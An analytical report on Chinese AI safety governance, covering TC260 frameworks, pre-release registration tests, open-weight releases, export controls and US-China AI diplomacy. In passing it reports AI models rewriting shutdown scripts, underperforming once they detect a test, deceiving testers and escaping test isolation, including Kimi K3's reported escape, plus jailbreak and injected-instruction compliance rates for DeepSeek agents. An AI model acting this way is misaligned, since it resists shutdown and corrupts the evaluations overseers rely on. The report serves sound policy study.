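A Chinese company can ignore a Politburo readout or a *Qiushi* essay without breaking the law. Party language can't restrain anyone until an agency writes it into a rule. Chinese agencies can impose fines under laws, regulations and formal ministry rules, but not under guidelines or a standards committee's advice.

| Document | Date | Legal force | Catastrophic risks it names |
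|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI services | July 2023 | Binding for services open to the public | None |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 | September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Guidance | Loss of control, misuse for weapons |
| Company safety commitments | December 2024 | Voluntary | None specifically, but they promise "frontier safety" research |
| Labelling rules for AI content | September 2025 | Binding | None |
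| Revised Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Binding, but its AI clause gives developers no new duties | None |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Guidance | "Operational loss of control" |

The only documents that name a catastrophic risk are non-binding. Cooperation advocates expect Beijing to adopt binding rules on such risks, while hawks think it prefers not to.

### How the frameworks treat loss of control

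The frameworks come from Technical Committee 260 (TC260), the national standards committee for cybersecurity. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists the danger that AI might copy itself and try to seize control from humans last among three "ethical risks", after discrimination and disruption of the traditional social order. It proposes two remedies for these risks, which are guarding against discrimination in training data and outputs, and adding emergency controls to AI systems in government and critical infrastructure. Emergency controls might help with a faulty system in a power station, but neither remedy would stop a model from copying itself onto other computers.

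The committee wanted developers to keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of their training data. It also proposed registering systems above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning power. This would have singled out the most capable models, but the committee gave no figure for the threshold.

In the September 2025 edition, the committee added the sudden "leap" in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. An expert commentary on the website of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) linked this principle to threats to human survival, according to The Straits Times. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that the drafters justified the update by citing AI breakthroughs "beyond expectation", including models that reason. The drafters also added a scheme for grading risks, which they intended each industry's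 regulators to adapt, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists some dangers previously treated as speculation about the future as defects in existing models. It says that a model may take system permissions without authorisation, deceive its testers or hide its capabilities. It cites industry reports of models that rewrote a shutdown script to keep working, models that deliberately did worse once they detected a test, and models that broke out of isolation and into real systems to improve their scores.

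The committee concluded that such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable. Alignment researchers share this worry, which is awkward for a government whose main safeguard is testing before release.

Other parts of the 2026 text are less encouraging. The committee asks for research into shared rules on "catastrophic risks", not for their adoption, and the same sentence makes innovation the top priority. As in 2024, it also lists foreign export controls among AI's inherent safety risks, so some items on the list are complaints about Washington rather than evidence of concern about dangerous AI.

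Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law told state television that the framework was not mandatory, but that regulators could use it as a yardstick for companies, according to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The CAC guided the drafting, according to the official announcement in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). It also decides which chatbots may launch, so companies that need its approval have a good reason to follow its advice, though they may have to guess which parts it will insist on.

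### What a developer must do before release

The binding process begins with the Interim Measures of July 2023, which cover chatbots, image generators and similar services offered to the public in China, but not models that a company uses only internally.

Under a technical document TC260 issued in February 2024, a developer has to check its training data and test its model on a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions in a separate set of at least 500 that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of another set of at least 500 that it should answer. Without that last requirement, a company could pass by building a chatbot that refused to discuss anything sensitive.

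The developer then applies for registration and gives regulators access to the model so they can check its performance themselves. Provincial and national cyberspace authorities must both approve the registration. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), the process resembles licensing, and 302 systems had completed it by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. The regulators' workload has probably grown a good deal since. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an estimate that China has nearly 1,000 large language models, though not all are necessarily public services.

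Since September 2025, companies must also label AI-generated content with both a visible notice and hidden data in the file. Labels help against the fake videos that worry the Minister of State Security, but not against an AI system that escapes human control.

Most of the 31 risks have little to do with catastrophe. They include discrimination, commercial violations and content that violates "core socialist values". TC260 did mention deception, self-replication and misuse for cyberattacks, but as long-term risks. Concordia AI says the registration tests mainly cover domestic concerns.

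The method would also be poorly suited to assessing catastrophic risks even if TC260 added questions about them. A question bank measures whether a model refuses, while a dangerous-capability test measures how much the model could help someone who got past its refusals, or what it could do on its own. A model can refuse 95% of forbidden questions and still be able to explain how to grow anthrax. China Media Project illustrated this difference between refusal and capability in 2025, when it obtained explosives and anthrax instructions from DeepSeek and Alibaba models.

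Some Chinese officials admit that the testing is incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, of a CAC technical centre, said in September 2026 that China urgently needed regular professional tests of models' safeguards and of contaminated training data, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. This system would also be sensible for catastrophic risks if the third parties knew what to look for.

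### Agents and the missing AI law

In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. The Straits Times reports that, under the guidelines, developers should be able to detect an agent's improper behaviour, intervene, block it and recover from it, and users should keep the final say over the agent's decisions.

These are among the abilities people would want if a powerful system stopped obeying. But "operational loss of control" could also describe an agent that deletes the wrong files, so the phrase does not prove that officials were thinking about catastrophe. The guidelines are more important as a change in what Beijing regulates. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told reporters that Beijing had turned from regulating what AI says to regulating what it does, according to The News International. She also thought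 neither China nor the United States was prepared for a real loss-of-control incident.

China has no comprehensive AI law. In May 2024 the State Council listed one as "under preparation", but two months later an official of the national legislature signalled that lawmakers would proceed gradually and rely on existing laws where they could. Lawmakers then added an AI clause to the Cybersecurity Law. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* says the clause creates no new binding obligations for developers, and describes it as part of a strategy of putting AI provisions into existing laws. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says the CAC has been in no hurry to write binding rules and keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

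Officials began to sound more urgent in the second half of 2026. A senior foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. On 3 November the national planning agency said China would accelerate legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported. These standards could cover training, which the registration rules leave out. However, the State Council had a law "under preparation" more than two years earlier, so the announcement is weak evidence that a law will appear soon.

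### What companies promised

Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, joined 15 other companies in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each promised to publish a framework defining which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported later that year that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments and that compliance in other countries was patchy.

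In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed domestic commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised "appropriate safety measures" for open-source projects and more research on frontier safety, but set no deadlines. A promise to do research is hard to break, and an outsider would struggle to show that a measure was not "appropriate". Companies renewed the pledges in July 2025 under China's new AI safety association, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek was not among them.

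Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, went further in 2025 by publishing a framework for managing frontier risks, written with Concordia AI, and the results of its own evaluations. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva security institute GCSP, notes that the framework requires tests for extreme risks before release. This shows that a Chinese institution can write such a policy and run the tests, but the framework does not oblige DeepSeek or Alibaba to do either.

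The companies have shown a few signs of change. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed the open release of its GLM-5.3 model on safety grounds. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI believed no Chinese lab had publicly given that reason before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. ByteDance set up a new safety department that autumn. By December Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, thought China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue.

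### What outside assessments found

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, the model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The US government has an interest in making Chinese AI look dangerous, and DeepSeek has released newer models since. But DeepSeek's own papers and China Media Project's tests also showed weak safeguards, so the DeepSeek model was probably less secure than the American ones, even if the exact multiple is wrong.

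The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI. A government that cared only about appearances would have had little reason to let CAICT publish this finding.

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit led by Max Tegmark, grades AI companies on their safety practices and disclosures. In July 2025 it gave Zhipu and DeepSeek an F, while Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. In December 2025 all three Chinese companies it graded got a D or lower, as did Meta and xAI. The institute acknowledged that its grades depend partly on kinds of disclosure that are less common in China, where firms answer mainly to regulators. A low grade is therefore stronger evidence that a company discloses little than that its systems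 are dangerous, although outsiders cannot rely on unpublished tests.

More recent results from Concordia AI's platform, which tracks risks in frontier models from China and other countries, are worrying. In May 2026 its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold. Concordia AI co-wrote the Shanghai lab's framework and advises on Chinese AI safety, so it has some stake in the subject, but that would not obviously lead it to publish bad news.

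Chinese labs mostly treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Several people the society spoke to in China said American chip restrictions made this worse by leaving labs with less computing power for tests. The shortage may limit elaborate evaluations of agents, but it is a poor excuse for failing to block a trick that was already three years old. People who want Washington to lift the restrictions also have a reason to make this argument.

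### What each account explains poorly

Advocates think Beijing is extending a working regulatory system to cover frontier risks. Regulators already examine public chatbots before release, and TC260 could add a test for dangerous capabilities by changing a technical standard, without waiting for an AI law. Sheehan points out that regulators have already extended tools built for controlling information to labels, companion chatbots and agents. In January 2025 TC260 proposed standards on loss of control and on misuse for cyberattacks. According to Concordia AI, a safety benchmark that CAICT helped launch in 2024 included questions about hazardous chemicals and anti-human tendencies in models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes how CAICT invites companies to have their models assessed, then issues certificates and publishes the results.

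The slow pace of the additions weakens this account. TC260 produced pass marks for political content about seven months after the Interim Measures. It first wrote about AI seizing control from humans more than two years ago, but developers still face no mandatory test for that or any similar risk. CAICT's assessments are voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can skip them.

A lack of expertise may explain part of the delay. It is much easier to tell whether an answer offends the Party than whether a model could help to design a pathogen. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that the bodies with authority in both countries lack the capacity to evaluate frontier models. This explanation is weaker now than it was in 2024, because Shanghai AI Lab has run relevant tests since 2025 and the government could ask it for help.

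Hawks see China's AI rules as a censorship system with some safety language attached. The Asia Society supports their main point. It found in 2026 that regulators were still concerned mostly with information security and political content, and much less with catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Hawks also doubt that Beijing enforces safety rules when growth is at stake. China Media Project gives the example of Hello Auto, which planned to put 70,000 self-driving vehicles on Chinese roads by 2027. In late 2025 one of its test cars ran over two pedestrians in Hunan province. China already had safety standards for such cars, but an industry insider said the company could not have gathered enough road data in the six months since its founding. One accident is weak evidence of a national pattern, though it fits the record of local governments that put growth ahead of rules.

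Censorship does not easily explain the content of the newer documents. Policing political speech does not require describing a model that rewrites its own shutdown script, and a guideline on how to block a misbehaving agent does little for censors. Commercial motives explain some of this content, since companies that sell agents abroad need customers to trust them. They explain less well why TC260 told Chinese developers that models may be deceiving their testers, since that warning is unlikely to attract customers.

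If hawks take the absence of mandatory tests for catastrophic capabilities as evidence that Beijing is not serious, they should conclude the same about Washington, which does not require such tests either. According to GCSP, the executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 ruled out compulsory licensing and set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. AI Governance Weekly (2026) reported that participation was still voluntary when the White House completed the testing programme in August and invited Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to take part. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, but does not require them to pass a test.

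The most careful American labs test for dangerous capabilities and publish far more than Chinese labs do, largely by choice. But the Chinese government requires more of its developers before release than the US federal government does. Because the dispute is about China's leaders, comparing governments is more relevant than comparing companies, and it makes the lack of catastrophic-risk tests look less distinctively Chinese.

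Hawks can reply that the lack of a test for catastrophic risk is more revealing in a country that already has compulsory tests. Beijing could add one to its existing licensing system, while Washington would have to create such a system, which Congress and the companies might resist. Chinese regulators make every public chatbot answer at least a thousand questions, many about politics, but have not yet required a test of whether the model could help build a biological weapon. This is good evidence that officials still rank political control above catastrophic risk in practice, but weaker evidence that they would refuse to add such a test if they came to think the danger was close.

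## Why China tolerates open-weight releases of its strongest models

China's registration rules cover AI services for the Chinese public, but several Chinese labs also release their strongest models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download, modify and run the trained parameters. A release can't be undone, and AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private systems that nobody monitors.

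Hawks infer from these releases that Beijing cannot be very worried. They reason that a government that feared catastrophic misuse or loss of control would not let its labs publish frontier weights that nobody can take back. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, was surprised in July 2026 that Beijing still allowed an open-weight release of such a capable model.

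The argument that a worried government would not allow these releases rests on what Beijing does, so doubts about the sincerity of its official statements do not weaken it. But it assumes that the published models are dangerous enough to alarm such a government, and that China gains too little from openness to justify the risk. It is also stronger for misuse than for loss of control, because a model that can escape might do so inside the lab before release, whereas a criminal usually can't use the model until it is available to download.

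### What the labs have published

DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the closed reasoning model it most resembled. In November 2025, Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which NIST, the American standards agency, judged to be the most capable Chinese model yet, though behind the leading American ones. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that by July 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had become the first Chinese language model to rank in the world's top three on leading benchmarks.

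Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. According to AKE Group's risk briefing *China* (2026), independent evaluators ranked it third among model families on several broad benchmarks, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that people in Silicon Valley usually estimate China's lag at about six months.

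Officials do not seem to have examined these models closely. ChinaTalk found no sign that the government checks releases for cyber or biological capabilities, and thought GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had come out without much scrutiny. But developers talk to regulators informally, so outsiders could easily miss a private approval. Webster argues that Beijing could certainly have stopped these releases, and that officials must therefore have found the risk acceptable.

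Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than its general ranking suggests. In July, AISI and its American counterpart had it attack a simulated corporate network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to NIST. In another test, it failed all 41 tasks involving flaws in part of the Chrome browser, while the best comparison models completed an average of 20, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

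These scores probably overstate the difference for an ordinary criminal. The testers had switched off some safeguards that the public versions of the American models keep on, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Frontier Security, the American firm that reported Kimi K3's escape from AISI's test environment in August, also found that the model lacked such safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). Unlike some American models, Kimi K3 did not attack outside organisations after it escaped.

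### A danger that officials may not see yet

Chinese leaders may fear future models and still think current ones are safe enough to publish. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that releasing the weights changes little, because few people have enough computing power to run such large models at a scale that would threaten China. The United States has enough, the engineer argued, but it already has better models. The engineer's employer depends on open releases, and the argument overlooks criminal groups that could rent or steal the computing power they need.

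Webster gives a better reason for calm, which is that American labs are ahead and will probably encounter any new danger first, so Beijing may expect to have time to block Chinese models that pose the same danger. If officials think this way, they can be expected to step in before a lab publishes the first Chinese model that can mount serious cyberattacks. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen that China might well decide such models were too dangerous to release. Washington also left most models alone until June 2026, when it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos because of the model's hacking ability.

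A plan to wait for American accidents could still fail. People can train a published model further and make it more dangerous than it was at release. Warning time may also be short, particularly for cyberattacks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes AISI's conclusion that defenders have only "a short window to prepare" before today's best hacking capabilities become available without the same safeguards.

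The hawks' inference therefore depends heavily on which model Beijing allows to be released. As an invented example, a frightened government might have had a 60% chance of allowing Kimi K3's release, and an unconcerned one a 95% chance. An observer who initially saw a 40% chance that Beijing was frightened would then lower that estimate to about 30%. For an open model as good at hacking as Mythos, the chances might be 10% and 70%, and its release would lower the same initial estimate to about 9%.

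### Influence and income

China gains a lot from releasing its models openly. Cheung and Wang report that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and that developers have built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen. They quote a Chinese law professor, Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt these models to accept Chinese technical standards too. Outside developers also improve the models for free, which helps a country short of advanced chips. Chinese chipmakers can also tune their hardware to run the models.

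If influence is the main motive, Beijing would accept more danger before restricting releases. It would then look for a compromise, such as publishing a weakened model and selling online access to the full one. A complete ban would be awkward because China promotes its open models to poorer countries as a development tool, and Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* suggests restrictions could undermine that pitch.

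Cheung and Wang add that Chinese ministries, banks and the military need the weights to run models offline on secret data. That is a good reason for a lab to give its weights to the Chinese government, but the lab could do so without releasing them publicly.

The labs have their own commercial reasons for releasing weights. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said that the company's flagship model was closed in 2024 and that DeepSeek's success with R1 changed its leaders' minds. He thought openness was also the only way into the American market, where customers would not trust a Chinese company's online service. Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 closed. With Qwen 3.8 it went back to publishing weights and asked other companies that host the model for a share of their revenue. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed.

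A lab driven by profit would publish or withhold a dangerous model depending on which made more money. Commercial motives explain why labs want to publish, but not why the state lets them. They do weaken the version of the hawks' argument that treats each release as Beijing's choice.

### Ignorance, or faith in openness

A worried government might also allow a dangerous release because it could not tell that the model was dangerous. Lily, a writer at ChinaTalk, points out that everyone with the expertise to brief Chinese leaders also has a stake in the AI industry. The government would then allow the release of a model capable of serious attacks by mistake, and crack down only after the damage was done. But a government that was really frightened would by now have asked Shanghai AI Lab to test whether models are dangerous.

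Some Chinese developers argue that openness is safer because security teams can inspect an open model, adapt it and use it for defence, according to The Straits Times. The investigation that relied on GLM-5.2 after the OpenAI incident supports their case. Someone who fully believed this argument would keep publishing models even when they could mount serious attacks, so that defenders everywhere had the models too.

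The benefit depends on defenders fixing flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. China is badly placed to do this if ChinaTalk is right that Chinese state-owned companies have notoriously poor cybersecurity.

### Three forecasts

Four ChinaTalk writers, including Jordan Schneider and Irene Zhang, estimated in July 2026 what would happen when a Chinese lab matched Mythos. In their open-release scenario, the lab publishes the weights within hours, and stricter licensing follows once people discover what the model can do. In the staged-access scenario, ministries and state companies get the model first and use it to find weaknesses in their own systems, while the Ministry of State Security looks for weaknesses to exploit abroad. Trusted companies get access next, and the public eventually gets a weakened version. In the state-secrecy scenario, the government keeps the full model secret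 indefinitely.

| Writer | Open release | Staged access | State secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

Schneider expects the security services to get their way because each other part of the state gains only a little from openness. Aqib raised his estimate of the chance of open release after Kimi K3 came out "without any fuss". Zhang expects regulators to act before risks spread, and thinks China's secret weapons programmes under Mao are a tempting precedent. All four put the chance of open release below 50%, so none treats Beijing's tolerance of current models as settled policy for much more dangerous ones.

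### What Beijing has done since

Officials began discussing limits before Kimi K3 appeared. Reuters reported on 7 July that the commerce ministry had spent a month talking to Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others about restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, including open ones. The report, carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), relied on three unnamed sources, two of whom said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China.

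That worry concerns an American weapon, but much of the agenda was about protecting Chinese technology. Officials also discussed harsher penalties for leaks and limits on who could fund AI start-ups. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* cites a *Financial Times* report that they were considering blocking foreigners from downloading the best weights while leaving online access open. Such a rule would keep the weights from foreign competitors as well as foreign criminals. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, that Beijing wanted the kind of control over releases that Washington had just acquired.

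On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and invited comments until 15 November (商务部, 2026). Companies had to start registering exports of these technologies immediately. The draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology that helps find software flaws. A ministry spokesperson said that malicious-code tools could threaten "the common security of humanity" (in translation) if they reached groups outside government, and that the controls would help keep AI under human control.

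This is better evidence of concern about misuse than the speeches, because the ministry linked the concern to a ban that would make Chinese exporters lose some business. But the same draft covers 12 solar-power technologies, so it is partly an effort to protect valuable industries.

The spokesperson said that companies could open-source AI technology under automatic licences, with approval almost as soon as they filed, and that the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain. An automatic licence presumably cannot override a ban, so the malicious-code tools would stay in China. But the technology for finding flaws, the ability that made Mythos alarming, is only restricted, which suggests that a lab could publish it with little delay. It is also unclear whether a general-purpose model that is good at hacking would count as either technology.

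Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a social media account affiliated with state television. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, adds that the controls would not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through apps and websites. By then the weights of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had held back in August on safety grounds, were also public, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

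So far, events look most like open release with some extra paperwork, plus one delay that a company announced itself. This favours Aqib's estimate over Schneider's only slightly, because Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 rivalled top American models in cybersecurity does not show that it matched Mythos, and Schneider was forecasting the next two years.

### If the releases stop

If a Chinese lab built a model as good as Mythos and did not publish it, Beijing might have stopped the release because it feared criminals would misuse the model, or because its security services wanted a weapon that nobody else had. The lab might also have decided to charge for access. Zhang thinks a secret model would be hard to detect, since outsiders cannot tell from satellite images which chips a data centre contains or how heavily it uses them.

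The government's use of the model would be better evidence of its motives than the secrecy. If it mainly feared misuse, it would want to repair the flaws the model found and warn foreign software makers whose products Chinese hospitals and power companies use. If it wanted a weapon, it would keep those flaws secret. In ChinaTalk's staged scenario, Beijing repairs Chinese systems while exploiting the same kinds of flaws abroad.

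Hawks who treat open-weight releases as proof that Beijing is indifferent to catastrophic risk should be careful about also treating secrecy as proof of aggression. If they do both, nothing Beijing did with a powerful model could count as evidence of fear.

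## China's AI diplomacy and the scientist dialogues

Beijing aims much of its AI diplomacy at poorer countries, to which it also offers its open models as a development tool. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a Beijing forum for governments in the Belt and Road infrastructure programme. A day earlier, the United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. Chinese officials had presumably finished the initiative's text by then, but they clearly had in mind the first American controls, imposed a year before.

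The fifth of the Initiative's 11 recommendations is that governments set up tests that depend on how risky an AI system is, and that developers make AI more predictable and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The phrase Xi used in Shanghai in July 2026 was therefore nearly three years old. It carries more weight coming from him, but it is weaker evidence of a recent change of mind than a new phrase would be.

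Two other recommendations relate to catastrophic risk. In the third, China asks countries to stop terrorists, extremists and organised criminals from misusing AI, and asks major powers to be prudent with military AI. In the tenth, it encourages the use of AI to guard against AI risks. The text refers to "unpredictable risks" but not to catastrophe. It makes developers responsible for keeping control, and does not explain what a government should do when a developer fails.

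The drafters were more pointed about access to technology. In the fourth recommendation, they said every country has an equal right to develop AI and opposed exclusive groups, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", Chinese diplomats' usual term for American sanctions and export controls. In the last, they called for a stronger voice for developing countries and supported talks at the United Nations about an international body for AI.

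### From Bletchley to Shanghai

Two weeks later, at Britain's first AI Safety Summit, China signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the United States, the European Union and others. They agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, "even catastrophic", harm, whether deliberate or unintentional, and that control problems could arise if a system did not behave as humans intended. This is probably the starkest language on AI that the Chinese government has endorsed. But Britain led the drafting, and the declaration is not binding.

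At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers issued a more detailed statement. They named AI systems that evade human oversight or copy themselves without permission, and called for thresholds beyond which risks would be severe. China attended but did not sign. Hawks can reasonably see this as Beijing backing away once the wording became concrete. However, the hosts had left China out of the leaders' session, so Beijing may have objected to its treatment rather than to the thresholds.

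Chinese leaders have also raised the subject on their own initiative. MIRI lists a January 2025 Davos speech by Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who sits on the Party's top committee. Ding compared safety to a car's brakes, without which a driver cannot accelerate with confidence. The comparison supports both safety measures and faster AI development.

Six months later, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Most of its 13 points cover innovation, infrastructure, data, energy, standards and help for developing countries. One, on safety, calls for risk assessments, shared information about threats, emergency procedures and research into making models easier to interpret. Li also proposed a new international organisation for AI.

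Xi launched that organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that its 29 founding members include Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia, but no major Western democracy. WAICO is based in Shanghai and has staff from Chinese ministries. Xi said it answered the "call of the Global South" for a greater say over AI, and promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

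### Safety, leadership and chips

WAICO is poorly suited to preventing a loss of control. Apart from China, none of the members that Hajdari names has a lab near the frontier. If the members all agreed to strict limits on self-improving AI, the limits would in practice affect only Chinese companies. The organisation is much better suited to spreading Chinese models and technical standards, and to giving Beijing friendly governments in UN discussions of AI.

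Advocates can say that Washington is partly responsible for this. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. China could hardly have recruited a government that opposed the whole idea. WAICO's members could also help counter misuse, since criminals can run an open model from almost any country.

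Xiao reports that some people in American policy circles see WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips and AI. Pax Silica probably did not prompt the idea, because Li proposed WAICO about five months before Washington launched the group. Rivalry may still have given Beijing a reason to open WAICO quickly.

A government can want safety, influence and chips at the same time, so its choices between them are better evidence of its priorities. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some Chinese analysts worry that moving too quickly towards a "G2", in which Washington and Beijing settle AI between themselves, would weaken China's claim to represent developing countries. Beijing agreed to bilateral talks anyway, which is modest evidence that it values something in them besides its standing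 in the Global South. That could be safety, but access to chips or equal status with the United States might explain the decision equally well.

### Geneva and the two years after it

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American team included Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led a group from several agencies, including the science ministry and the Cyberspace Administration. According to Geopolitechs, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese criticised American restrictions on China's AI industry.

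Some Americans complained in private that China had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials, who did not seriously discuss the dangers of frontier models. This is some of the hawks' better evidence, since a government that wants to solve a problem can send people who understand it. The evidence is weaker because this was a first meeting, and both sides were still working out what to talk about. The United States also gave China little reason to send specialists later. A few months after the meeting, it hosted a gathering of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China.

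In August 2024, Jake Sullivan and Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, discussed a second round of the intergovernmental AI dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. The second round did not take place before Biden left office. Under Trump, the two governments argued mainly about chips until spring 2026, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials in Washington. A Treasury official said on 24 April that AI would be on the agenda when Trump visited Xi.

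After the visit, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to government talks on AI. Its spokesman said the two countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries signed nothing on AI, as Stan (2026) notes in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

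Kratsios met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, over the summer at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where both countries signed a set of principles on emerging technologies, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. In late August, Chinese officials and scholars discussed AI in Beijing with Americans from outside government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then led the American side in formal talks on the weekend before Xi's September visit to Washington. These talks were part of consultations on trade, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). This arrangement makes it easier for either side to bargain over safety and tariffs together.

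### Comparing the two governments' accounts

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised the misuse of AI, including by China | Objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreed to start talking about best practices and guardrails | Agreed to hold talks on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November and a channel for incidents | An AI dialogue in November and a channel for incidents |
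| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails", and humans involved in military decisions | More communication about AI's security risks, and AI always under human control |

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the U.S. and Chinese accounts from September side by side, and they are almost the same apart from the name of the technology. Because two governments with different interests published nearly identical words, outsiders can be fairly sure that they agreed on the dialogue and the channel.

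The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text, published the next day, still called it AI. Beijing replied politely, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The White House had apparently reported as an agreement what Beijing saw as Trump's own choice of words. This discrepancy is small, but it is a reason for caution about later American announcements that China has not repeated.

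The accounts from Shenzhen need that caution. Trump met Xi on 19 November and said the next day that they would "do some joint guardrails". In the Xinhua report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. The report mentions neither guardrails nor the commitment on military decisions that Bessent described to CNBC.

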